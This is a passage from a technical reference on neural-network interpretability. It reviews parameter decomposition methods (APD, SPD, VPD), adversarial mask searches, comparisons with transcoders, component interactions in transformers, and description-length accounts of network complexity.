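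APD and SPD gave different results on the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 components, one per function. APD split the output matrix in the same way, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents, many of which were active at once regardless of which function the input required. Bushnaq and colleagues treat these as one component of rank 50 and think APD's result was an error caused by a poor choice of how many components to keep per input, a number that SPD doesn't need. SPD also worked on a version with 51 neurons spread over three layers, whereas APD had difficulty with more than two layers.

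The method still needs tuning. If the penalty on the importances is too small, one feature activates many subcomponents, and if it is too large, necessary subcomponents get importances well below 1 and the output matrix splits into about 100 pieces. Results on the multi-layer networks also varied with the random seed.

### Does SPD leave linear maps whole?

The unsplit output matrix led a reader in an online forum to object that SPD can only find an exact basis for a weight matrix's inputs or return the whole linear map. In the 50-neuron network, SPD had simply split the input matrix into its 100 input directions and had left the output matrix, which the reader considered the interesting part, whole. Every MLP output matrix in a transformer writes linearly to the residual stream, so the reader expected SPD to reveal little about those matrices.

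One of the authors replied that SPD leaves a matrix whole only if the network uses it as a single linear map. If the matrix feeds into a nonlinearity that isn't always switched on, SPD will usually split it. The author also expects many output matrices to be single maps, because reading out each computation's result separately would add a lot of noise in a network that computes in superposition. The author had assumed the opposite in earlier theoretical work until a colleague corrected the mistake.

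The 2 × 2 identity matrix shows why splitting a linear map by feature can fail (the calculation is this reference's own). Let the five features point along unit vectors d₁ to d₅, forming a regular pentagon. The obvious split has one piece per feature, (2/5) d_i d_iᵀ, and the five pieces add up to the identity. But when only the first feature is active, its piece passes on 40% of the signal, and the other four supply the remaining 60%. The network therefore needs all five pieces on every input, so this split has no advantage over a split into two pieces.

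This answers the objection for maps that are linear from end to end. The reader had a stronger objection on a narrower point. SPD found more components than the smaller dimension of a matrix, such as five in a 2 × 5 matrix, but no toy network in the paper shows it finding more than the larger dimension. The author acknowledged this but was fairly confident that SPD could do it. The author also agreed that the 50-neuron network was a worse test than the team had hoped, given the doubts about whether it computes in superposition.

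### First applications to transformers

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith extended SPD to small transformers. A component's importance at one word can depend on the other words in the text. In their example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows. A function that processes each word separately would have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, so they added a small attention layer that lets the function use the context.

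They first decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier occurrence of a marker and repeat the token that followed it. The first layer copies information from the marker to the next token, and the second layer finds that token from the end of the text. SPD recovered these two steps with a single subcomponent in each of five weight matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the token. With masks set equal to the importances, the decomposed model's output differed from the original's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.0001. The divergence between their attention patterns was 0.385 in the first layer and 0.002 in the second.

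The close match in output is weaker evidence than it looks because Christensen and Smith included this kind of reconstruction in their training loss, alongside the random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues later warned that training on such masks makes nearly perfect reconstruction easy but doesn't show that the decomposition captures more of the original computation.

The second experiment decomposed GPT2-small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing two directions for Bryant, or one for Woods, in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to predict the right sport and hardly affected its prediction for the other sentence. After the suppression for Woods, the model could still produce his name when prompted for golf's most famous athlete.

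With so little data, a decomposition can fit the two sentences by writing new computation into weights that they don't use. Christensen and Smith countered this by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time, so any new computation had to work alongside original layers. Even so, the two sentences have fewer than 20 token positions between them, each with about 50,000 outputs, so to second order they can constrain at most about a million of the model's 85 million dimensions (the reference's own estimate). The suppression test is better evidence, because it changed the original model and had specific effects.

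### Searching for the worst mask

Random masks rarely reach the corner of the box where a backup problem shows up. If u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average of u² is 1/3. With both importances at zero, the expected loss in the backup example is therefore 1/9, which training can easily detect. But suppose that the network has ten interchangeable components, any one of which is enough. The loss is then the product of ten squares, and its expected value is

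(1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000017

Removing all ten still gives a loss of 1. Only about four random masks in a billion would make at least half of the output wrong.

Whether SPD gives any copy a positive importance then depends on the size of the penalty. By this reference's calculation, the best solution for p = 1 and a penalty coefficient β gives one copy an importance of max(0, 1 − β · 3ⁿ/2), where n is the number of copies. The table uses β = 0.003, the value from the smallest toy network, and counts only the main reconstruction loss.

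| Copies | Expected loss, random masks | Importance of one copy, random masks | Largest loss | Importance of one copy, worst mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9985 |
| 5 | 0.0041 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.9985 |
| 6 | 0.0014 | 0 | 1 | 0.9985 |
| 10 | 0.000017 | 0 | 1 | 0.9985 |

With six or more copies, training with random masks leads to the conclusion that the network needs none of the copies. Training against the worst mask instead gives one copy an importance near 1, however many copies there are.

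VPD approximates the worst mask by gradient ascent, adjusting the values r to maximize the reconstruction loss while training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to minimize it. Restarting the search at each training step would take a lot of compute, so Bushnaq and colleagues carry the values over from one batch to the next and update them three times per step. They also keep the random masks, with equal weight, mainly because training can otherwise stall early on.

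An adversarial search with no limits would be too strict. In a network with superposition, each inactive component may add a little noise to the output. In this report's own example, 10,000 components each contribute 0.001 with a random sign, so the total is typically around 0.1. A search that removed only the negative contributions would leave a total of about 5, even though no single component does anything useful. To discourage this, VPD's evaluation applies the same r values to every input in a batch, so the search can't tune them to the noise on a single input. The search can still easily find a missing backup, because removing every copy does damage on all the inputs that need one.

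VPD also closes a loophole in faithfulness. The subcomponents never add up exactly to the original weights, and the small remainder could contain computation that the decomposition misses. VPD therefore defines a Δ-component for each matrix,

Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

so that the sum is exact. The importance of Δ is zero by definition, which means that the search may remove any fraction of it. A further loss keeps Δ small.

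The last new loss penalises each subcomponent by an amount that grows more than proportionally with the number of inputs on which it is important. Without this loss, a rank-one subcomponent sometimes took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input was positive and the other when it was negative. The later section on description lengths explains the loss's formula.

### Decomposing a language model

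Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to the 24 weight matrices in the four layers of their 67-million-parameter model, but not to the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. A single transformer computes all the importances from activations throughout the model. It has about 540 million parameters by our count, eight times as many as the model it helps decompose.

Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 stayed in use. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero at a given position in a text. The query matrix of the second layer, which helps determine what each position attends to, has 768 rows and columns but only 15 subcomponents in use. Unless that matrix is close to rank 15, most of it lies in directions that the model almost never needs. That would be degeneracy over the whole dataset, the kind that the 2024 theory measures (this inference is the report's own).

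These counts don't settle the forum dispute. They average about 415 subcomponents per matrix, while every matrix has at least 768 rows and columns.

If the box were perfectly flat, the model's loss would be the same for all allowed masks. The table shows how much the loss varies with Δ left out. The last column gives the share of the original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
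|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The model performs better when random masks leave the unimportant subcomponents partly in place than when those subcomponents are removed entirely, so together they must contribute something. Still, 11.8% compares well with the one similar figure in the literature, the 10% recovered when researchers replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse approximation.

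Adversarially chosen masks do far more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's is 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. The masks found after 160 and 320 steps are therefore much worse than uniform guessing, even though the search can remove only what VPD has marked as unimportant.

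The decomposition therefore roughly meets the box condition for typical masks but fails it for the worst ones. The box could fail to be flat because unimportant subcomponents back each other up, as in the running example, or because many small independent effects add up. One could distinguish these explanations by comparing the damage from removing a group with the damage from removing its members one by one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because of the noise problem. They think much more robustness is achievable but don't know how much is enough.

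The adversarial loss helps. In a control run without it, the model's loss was much higher when the masks removed most of each unimportant subcomponent. The example with ten copies behaves the same way. Its loss is about 0.000001 after removing half of each copy, 0.12 after removing nine-tenths of each, and 1 after removing all of them completely.

### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternatives to parameter decomposition replace parts of the model with something simpler. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with single-layer transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several layers. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD had the lower loss at a given level of sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts.

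That comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. The best transcoders raised the model's loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

But those transcoders worked only under the conditions they were trained in. When transcoders trained on the original model's activations received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on inputs with errors did badly on the original activations. VPD stayed within the same range in both conditions, as expected of a method that trains on many different partial removals. This is better evidence for VPD than the first comparison, because a faithful account of a layer should work whether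 or not its inputs contain errors.

Transcoders also suffer from feature splitting, which means that they divide a general feature into narrower and narrower ones as they are given more units. The box condition should prevent this. Suppose that the network has one mechanism P, and a decomposition lists ten copies of it, each marked as important for a tenth of the inputs (the example is this reference's own). The decomposition also includes a remainder of −9P to make the sum correct. Using only the marked copy would give perfect outputs, but an allowed mask can keep all ten copies and remove the remainder, which makes the mechanism ten times as strong as it should be.

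For the same reason, a flat box lets us combine explanations of different inputs. If one set of subcomponents explains the output on one input and a second set explains the output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both inputs, because the combined set is another corner of each input's box.

The experiment supports this. As Bushnaq and colleagues raised the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the earlier one, whereas the transcoders used almost all their available units. In a second test, 57.0% of the units in smaller single-layer transcoders had several close matches in larger ones, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. This second result is harder to interpret because VPD subcomponents from different runs often have no close match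 at all.

### Agreement between random seeds

If a network has one true set of mechanisms, a good method should find it on every run. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five random seeds and scored how similar each subcomponent was to its closest counterpart in another run, with 1 meaning identical directions.

| Objects compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions U | 0.48 |
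| VPD, read directions V | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |

VPD's directions agree much more than those of randomly initialised subcomponents, which score about 0.13, and slightly more than those of transcoders trained on the final output. But they agree much less than those of transcoders trained in the usual way.

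Some disagreement between runs is harmless because subcomponents that are always active together can divide up their joint map in many equally good ways, as with the identity matrix. Grouping such subcomponents into components should remove this disagreement, but it raises the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either the grouping is poor, which it may be because the team didn't tune it carefully, or the runs differ in more than how they divide up joint maps.

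Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct decomposition. They argue that networks have so much degeneracy that many different decompositions might be equally faithful. The backup example is a simple case, since either component can be the one with an importance of 1. But the low agreement between runs isn't good evidence for that view yet, because none of these decompositions fully satisfies the box condition, and some of the differences may just be errors.

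## Interactions among components that are active together

The box condition concerns the components that an input doesn't need. Even if a decomposition met it perfectly, the components the input needs could still depend on each other in complicated ways. The components sum to the network's weights, but the network's output isn't a linear function of those weights, so the effects of two components on the output may not add up.

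### A neuron that needs two components

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, so that its output is ReLU(z − 1) for a total input z, and two components each add 0.6 to z when active. If only one is active, z is 0.6 and the output is 0. If both are active, z is 1.2 and the output is 0.2, so the neuron computes something like a logical "and". (This example and the calculations that use it are original to this report.)

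Both components have a causal importance of 1, because removing even a small part of either lowers the output. But they would also have a causal importance of 1 in a network that combined them quite differently. The table compares the threshold neuron with a unit that adds 0.1 from each component and a unit that multiplies their contributions.

| Masks on the two components | Threshold | Sum | Product |
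|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 and 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

In all three cases the box shrinks to the single point where both masks are 1, so it is trivially flat. One has to try masks outside the box to find out what the components do together.

Checking these interactions soon becomes a lot of work, since a hundred active components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The language model from the previous section uses 205 subcomponents at an average position in a text, which makes 20,910 pairs. Most of these pairs may hardly interact, but we can't tell from the importances which ones do.

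### Where the link weights go

The 2024 argument for modularity had a similar gap because it compared networks with fixed links between modules and did not count the link parameters. Parameter decomposition has to include them because its components must sum to the network's weights. Each link weight therefore belongs to one component or is shared among several.

Decomposition tends to merge a link between two components into one of them, as a small layer shows (again the reference's own example). The layer has two inputs and two outputs. Each input feeds its own output with a weight of 1, and a link of 0.3 runs from the first input to the second output. The two inputs are rarely non-zero together. If the link had its own subcomponent, the first input would need two subcomponents. The link can instead be merged with the first main weight. The merged subcomponent still has rank one, since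 it reads only the first input, which it multiplies by 1 for the first output and by 0.3 for the second. Each input then needs only one subcomponent, so the minimality loss is lower. The link is now part of the first component, and the decomposition does not identify it as a connection between two parts.

If the second output then feeds a neuron with a threshold, the two components can interact there whenever both inputs are present. None of VPD's loss terms penalises this interaction, whereas in the 2024 theory each link at least carried a penalty that depended on its strength.

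Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they don't select subcomponents for simple interactions. They speculate that training favours simple interactions anyway, because it is hard for many subcomponents to be removable if many of them interact. This is partly right, since a flat box does rule out interactions among the removable components as long as the important ones stay intact. But once two components are both important, the losses don't constrain how they interact. The pressure therefore limits how many components can interact on a given input without making their interactions simpler.

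### Overlap in the MLP layers

Interactions between subcomponents in a transformer are easy to describe at the matrices that lead into the MLP neurons and those that produce queries, keys and values. These matrices receive the outputs of earlier subcomponents almost linearly, with only a normalisation step in between. Interactions are harder to describe at the matrices that come after the neurons and the attention heads, because a subcomponent's input there can depend nonlinearly on many earlier subcomponents at once.

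Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect fewer interactions than this allows. Suppose one MLP layer both looks up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and adds up months of the year. If these two circuits interacted, they would corrupt each other's results, so training should prevent them from interacting. The argument is plausible for unrelated circuits that are active on the same input. It doesn't cover related subcomponents, such as those that help to close brackets, which may well benefit from interacting, or the few subcomponents that are active almost everywhere. Bushnaq and colleagues expect both kinds to interact, but think that small groups and a few exceptions would still be manageable.

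They also made a rough measurement. For two subcomponents c and c′ of the matrix that leads into the neurons, they computed how much their weights overlap and how much they are active together:

I(c, c′) = (Σ |U_ic| |U_ic′| / Σ U_ic²) × (Σ |s_c| |s_c′| / Σ s_c²)

The first two sums run over the neurons i, and the other two run over positions in the text. Here s is a subcomponent's activation, counted only at positions where the subcomponent is important. The value of I(c, c) is always 1, so the other values are relative to c's interaction with itself.

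In the model's first layer, most values of I were much smaller than 1. Quite a few were large, but many of these were between subcomponents that the clustering step had put into the same component, or involved a small set of subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. This fits the theoretical argument, but the large values within components are less informative because they partly result from the method. The clustering groups subcomponents that are often important at the same position, and the second factor of I is also higher for such subcomponents.

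The measure also records overlap, whether or not the components interact nonlinearly. The two components that each add 0.6 to a neuron have I = 1, and they would still have I = 1 if the neuron's threshold were 0, even though their effects would then add exactly. A small value can be misleading too. If one component adds 0.98 and the other 0.05 to a neuron with a threshold of 1, the neuron produces output only when both are active, but I is only 0.05 in one direction (it is 19.6 in the other). The model's own neurons respond more smoothly than ReLU, which would soften such effects without removing them. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and point out that it doesn't track how much an interaction affects the model's output.

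The second layer had particularly many interactions. The paper presents this as a further sign that its decomposition of that layer is "somewhat pathological". The layer also has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers. But the interactions may instead arise because the model combines more things in that layer. One can't treat many interactions as a sign of a bad decomposition and also use few interactions elsewhere as evidence that components are naturally separate.

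### Removing two subcomponents at once

Removing subcomponents one at a time and then together is a more direct test. In one of the paper's examples, the model reads an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, and must predict the closing bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two subcomponents that contribute most directly to this prediction, one in the third layer's MLP and one in the fourth's. The log-odds in the table, ln(p/(1 − p)), were calculated for this reference.

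| Removed from the model | Probability of closing bracket | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.547 | 0.19 |
| One | 0.158 | −1.67 |
| The other | 0.243 | −1.14 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 |

The effects don't add when measured in probability. Removing the two components separately lowers the probability by 0.389 and 0.304, which sum to 0.693, more than the original probability. Removing both lowers it by 0.501. In log-odds, the separate reductions are 1.86 and 1.32, which sum to 3.19 before rounding, almost the same as the joint reduction of 3.22. So nearly all of the apparent interaction comes from the last step, where the model converts its scores into probabilities.

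This is somewhat surprising, because the paper's analysis suggests that the earlier subcomponent also acts through the later one. If most of its effect took that route, removing both should have a much smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Either the route is weak here or something else offsets it. This result comes from only one pair on one prompt, but it shows that a claim about non-additive effects needs to specify the scale.

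### Attention as a sum over pairs

In attention layers, some of the interactions are explicit. A head scores each earlier position by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. If one splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, the matrix that determines the scores becomes a sum over pairs:

W_QK = Σ V_Q,c (U_Q,c · U_K,c′) V_K,c′ᵀ

The query subcomponent c and the key subcomponent c′ each detect something in the text, and the dot product in the middle, taken within one head, gives the strength of their interaction. This strength also depends on the distance between the two positions, because this model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so each head has 720 pairs, which is few enough to examine.

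Bushnaq and colleagues found that one query and one key subcomponent in that layer, important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, together make several heads attend to the tokens just before the current one. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Removing the query subcomponent from the model also greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect.

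The same query subcomponent also interacts with a second key subcomponent, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation and line breaks. Together they make the model attend further back, to the last boundary in the text. The query subcomponent's effect therefore depends on which key subcomponent it interacts with.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active in both "she is" and "there is", but usually important only in the second. It needs a matching key, which one key subcomponent supplies for the word "it" and another supplies mainly for "there". Its importance therefore depends on whether one of these is active earlier in the text, much as each component in the threshold example matters only when the other is present. The detector isn't very precise and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

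The sum over pairs is exact for the scores, but the attention comes from a softmax, so each position's share also depends on the scores of all the others. In an example made up for this reference, a position has the same score as ten others, so it gets 9% of the attention. A pair that adds 2 to its score raises this to 42%. A second such pair raises it to 85%, so the two pairs together add 75 percentage points, although each would add only 33 by itself. The interactions in attention layers are therefore simple up to the softmax and less simple after it.

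### A circuit for one pronoun

To follow a computation through all four layers, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The team relearned the importances for this one prediction and kept only the subcomponents it needs. When they trained against adversarial masks, 150 subcomponents remained. When they used the importances themselves as masks, without random or adversarial ones, six remained.

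| Masks used for testing | Probability of "her", 150 subcomponents | Probability of "her", 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Importances as masks | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways, which are also the most prominent in the larger set. One carries the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next word, through the attention heads of the last layer. Removing the subcomponent at the end of this pathway from the original model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway starts from the verb "lost" and makes an object pronoun more likely. The same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

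However, the six subcomponents leave out most of the computation. They don't suppress other pathways that would predict other words, so the prediction fails when an adversary chooses which parts of those pathways to switch on. They also assign "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is another sign that they don't reproduce it faithfully. The larger set is more robust, but it still loses some probability under adversarial masks, and the authors don't try to explain the whole set.

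The sentence "The prince lost his crown" gives a set of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also in the set for the princess sentence at the same positions. A smaller version of the prince set has six subcomponents. Running the princess sentence with those six gives "his", which suggests that the model predicts male pronouns unless something overrides that default. An override is an interaction between subcomponents, so listing the subcomponents that are important for "his" doesn't reveal it.

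### What an attribution graph leaves out

The diagrams of these circuits are attribution graphs, in which each edge estimates how strongly one subcomponent (the source) influences another (the target) on a given prompt. The estimate is the product of the source's activation, the source's importance, and the gradient of the target's activation with respect to the source's activation. To measure only direct influence, the team blocks gradients that pass through other subcomponents.

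Bushnaq and colleagues claim that explaining such a graph does not amount to explaining the network's computation. The threshold neuron is an example. When both components are active, the neuron is above its threshold and the gradient is 1, so each component gets an attribution of 0.6. These attributions add up to 1.2, but the neuron's output is only 0.2, and removing either component lowers it by 0.2, not by 0.6. A neuron with a threshold of 0 would output 1.2 with the same attributions, so the graph doesn't show whether a neuron needs both components or simply adds them.

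The authors say that one can't compute the model's output from the graph alone. A full explanation would replace each edge with a rule for how the target depends on all its sources together. They see the work on nonlinear interactions as a first step towards such rules.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

They also claim, more ambitiously, that explanations of individual inputs could in principle be combined until they cover the whole network. As the previous section described, if a decomposition is robust to adversarial ablation, one can combine the components that explain one input with those that explain another.

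The authors point out that robustness rules out decompositions with a separate component for every training input, which would amount to a lookup table. The claim is correct to that extent.

That claim is about weights, though, and combining weights isn't the same as combining explanations. Suppose the first component reads feature 1, writes 1 to neuron A and writes 0.6 to neuron C, which has a threshold of 1 (again the reference's own example). The second component reads feature 2, writes 1 to neuron B and also writes 0.6 to C. On an input with only feature 1, the first component is important because of A, and C stays inactive. On an input with only feature 2, the second component is important because of B, and C again stays inactive. Someone who studied both inputs would conclude that one component handles A and the other handles B. The union of the two components is the whole network,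 so it gives the right output on both inputs. On an input with both features, it also correctly gives C an output of 0.2, which no one would expect from the two explanations.

So the condition guarantees that the combined components still work on the inputs already studied. To predict what happens on a new combination of features, one also needs the rules for how components interact. One could learn about C by studying an input that contains both features, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

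In practice the guarantee is also only approximate, because the language model's decomposition fails under the worst masks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that, for practical purposes, the decomposition is robust enough if it survives the ablations people are likely to perform. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and want the model to behave as before on everything else.

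The standard seems reasonable, and a simple test for aggregation follows from it. One could take pairs of inputs, keep the union of their important subcomponents, and measure the error on both, then repeat this with larger groups. The authors suggest improving training in a similar way, by focusing the adversarial search on sums of the subcomponents that are important for other inputs in the same batch, since these masks matter most for combining explanations.

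### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If components are independent, changing one should not disturb the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. In one matrix of the third layer's MLP, they found six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. To make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, they changed the write direction of one subcomponent to that of the letter "o" and kept its read direction the same.

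The edit worked as intended, with some side effects. The team also trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix that gradient descent learns from examples. An adapter trained on 947 examples outperformed the manual edit both near emoticons and elsewhere. An adapter trained on only ten examples did better than the edit near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The manual edit is therefore competitive when there is little data, and it is much easier to understand than a trained adapter. But the team says it cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it.

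The result is some evidence of independence, because it shows that this subcomponent responds mainly to emoticons. Otherwise, the letter "o" would have appeared in many other places. But it doesn't show that the six emoticon subcomponents work independently of each other, because the edited one now writes so strongly that it can outweigh the other five.

The side effects also point to a gap in the box condition (this inference is the reference's own). The condition covers shrinking a removable subcomponent but not giving it a new write direction. On many inputs, a subcomponent may be slightly active but still removable because what it writes doesn't affect later layers. If it writes in a new direction, it may affect them. The authors mention that side effects may also arise because the fourth layer processes the altered signal before it reaches the output.

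### Are the components separate mechanisms?

Interactions make it harder to say what counts as a separate mechanism. Filan raised a version of this problem with Sharkey in 2025, when APD was the only method of its kind. He found it strange that a component could be any mixture of the network's parameters, such as three times one weight minus two times another, rather than a subset of them. Sharkey replied that nobody should assume in advance which directions in parameter space are natural. Networks tend to align somewhat with their individual neurons, and he expected APD to detect this alignment where it occurs, although he wasn't sure that any part of the objective explicitly favours it.

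Sharkey also gave an argument for doing without a true decomposition. If you designed a network yourself and someone described it correctly, but with more components or more complicated ones than you had in mind, you would say your description was better, but not that theirs was false. The best explanation of a natural network may likewise just be the shortest and simplest one. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues similarly concede that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist at all in networks that aren't toys.

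This reply is reasonable, but it makes interactions more important. If components are justified because they keep the explanation short, then the rules for how they combine are part of the explanation and should count towards its length. By that standard, the emoticon subcomponents are good candidates for separate mechanisms, because one can describe them with little reference to anything else. The query subcomponent that is active on nearly every token is a much weaker candidate, because its function changes with the key it is paired with. Bushnaq and colleagues think researchers could work out the interactions of a small number of such subcomponents one by one. That may be true of a four-layer model, but they haven't yet done it.

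## Two description lengths: the learning coefficient and the list of active components

Parameter decomposition and the loss-degeneracy account both use minimum description length, the principle that the shortest description of some data is the best one, but they apply it to different descriptions. The learning coefficient measures how many bits it takes to state a network's weights, while parameter decomposition counts the bits needed to list the components that the network uses on each input.

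### Stating the weights once

Suppose a sender wants to transmit n data points. The sender and the receiver both know a network's architecture, but only the sender knows its weights. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits the weights and then the data, encoded with the network's predictions. An outcome with predicted probability p has a code length of −log p, so better predictions make the second part shorter. Natural logarithms give lengths in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

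Weights are real numbers, so the sender has to round them. Rounding that raises the average loss by ε adds nε to the second part. For a single weight with the loss w² (this example is the reference's own), an error of 1/√n adds one nat in total, however large n is, so stating w more precisely saves little. A grid with that spacing has √n points per unit of length, and picking one of them takes ½ log n, or about 10 bits for a million data points. With the loss w⁴, an error of n^(−1/4) also adds one nat, so 5 bits are enough. A weight that doesn't affect the loss needs no bits. In all three cases, the length needed to state the weight is λ log n, with λ equal to 1/2, 1/4 and 0 respectively.

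Urdshals and colleagues prove that such a code exists in general. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a finite set of reference networks, chosen so that every possible network lies within ε of one of them. They give shorter codes to reference networks whose behaviour takes up more of parameter space. Up to a constant, the code length is −log V(ε), where V(ε) is the volume of weights that behave like the reference network to within ε. A looser tolerance shortens the first part of the message and lengthens the second, and the best compromise is a tolerance proportional to 1/n. Compared with an ideal code based on the true data distribution, the message is then longer by

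R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where m is the multiplicity and the last term doesn't grow with n. The leading term is the complexity term of the free energy from the first section, read as a code length.

The theorem assumes the conditions of Watanabe's theory and also that the data points are independent. The team calls the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, although one can treat each full context window as a single data point. The proof also relies on a code that nobody could use for a large model, because the set of reference networks would be far too big to construct.

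### Compression tests on language models

Practical compression often rounds every weight to the same grid. Urdshals and colleagues estimate how fine this grid has to be by requiring that a grid cell have no more volume than the low-loss region. A model with d weights then needs about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. They tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Their models had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the checkpoints ran from training step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they estimated λ by sampling nearby weights. They also rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids, clipping extreme values at whatever threshold gave the lowest loss, and recorded the number of grid intervals at which the loss had risen by 0.5.

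Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids. In each model the relation was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98 when checkpoints outside that range were excluded. Other kinds of compression tracked λ less closely. When the team replaced some weight matrices with low-rank approximations, checkpoints with a higher λ mostly tolerated less compression, but the curve for the largest model levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend, but adding noise of the same size to every weight gave more complicated results. The results of removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ.

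These experiments support using λ to rank checkpoints, but they don't confirm the formula. The formula makes the number of bits linear in λ, whereas the fits are linear in the number of intervals, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. The formula's values are also too small. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, so at a tolerance of 0.5 the formula gives even the smallest model less than 0.0001 bits per weight (the reference's own calculation), while a grid with only three values per weight already takes more than one bit. The team lists these unrealistically low estimates among the problems of its method. It also notes that the estimates are sensitive to a temperature setting and are unstable at the only value justified by theory.

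Part of the mismatch would remain even with perfect estimates. Suppose the loss is w₁² and w₂ is free (again the reference's own example). The formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, but w₁ needs ½ log₂(1/ε), and a shared grid uses the same number for w₂, which needs none. Uniform rounding therefore can't save bits on free directions as the theoretical code does.

Training time could also confound the correlation, because λ and the critical number of intervals both tend to rise during training. The team's plots of the number of intervals against training step look much like those against λ. Two unrelated properties that both grew during training would show a similar correlation. Comparing networks with the same loss but different λ would be more informative.

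### Stating what each input uses

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses a different description length. Braun and colleagues want to minimise the complexity, in bits, of the components that a network uses on an input. They start with the case where all C components are rank-one matrices in a single layer. Stating every component's attribution with α bits of precision takes Cα bits. If most attributions are zero, listing only the active components takes fewer bits, with log₂ C bits for each index and α bits for each attribution. With 130 components, one of them active, and α = 8, the full table takes 1,040 bits and the list takes about 15 (the numbers are chosen for this reference).

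A component of higher rank still needs only one index, but it needs α bits for each rank. The code length for an input x is therefore

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank(P_c))

where the sum runs over the active components and the rank is the total over all of a component's weight matrices. APD's minimality loss approximates the first term and its simplicity loss approximates the second.

Two rank-one pieces that are always active together have a description length of 2 log₂ C + 2α as separate components and log₂ C + 2α as one, so merging them saves the log₂ C needed for a second index. If they are only sometimes active together, merging also adds α to the description length for each input that uses only one of them. A higher α therefore favours components of lower rank, and as α goes to infinity they all have rank one. At α = 0, all components merge and the decomposition returns the whole network.

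In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why the receiver would want a separate attribution for each rank, since knowing which components are active is enough to add them up. One author agreed that this part of the argument was unsatisfying and suggested that the receiver might be someone studying the network, who wants a short summary of its computations that is easy to unpack.

### Why frequent use costs more

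In adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), every subcomponent has rank one, so rank can't distinguish simple subcomponents from complicated ones. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network with 64 rank-one circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, so the sum of each group still has rank one. The importance minimality loss doesn't favor 64 subcomponents over eight, because each input needs one subcomponent either way.

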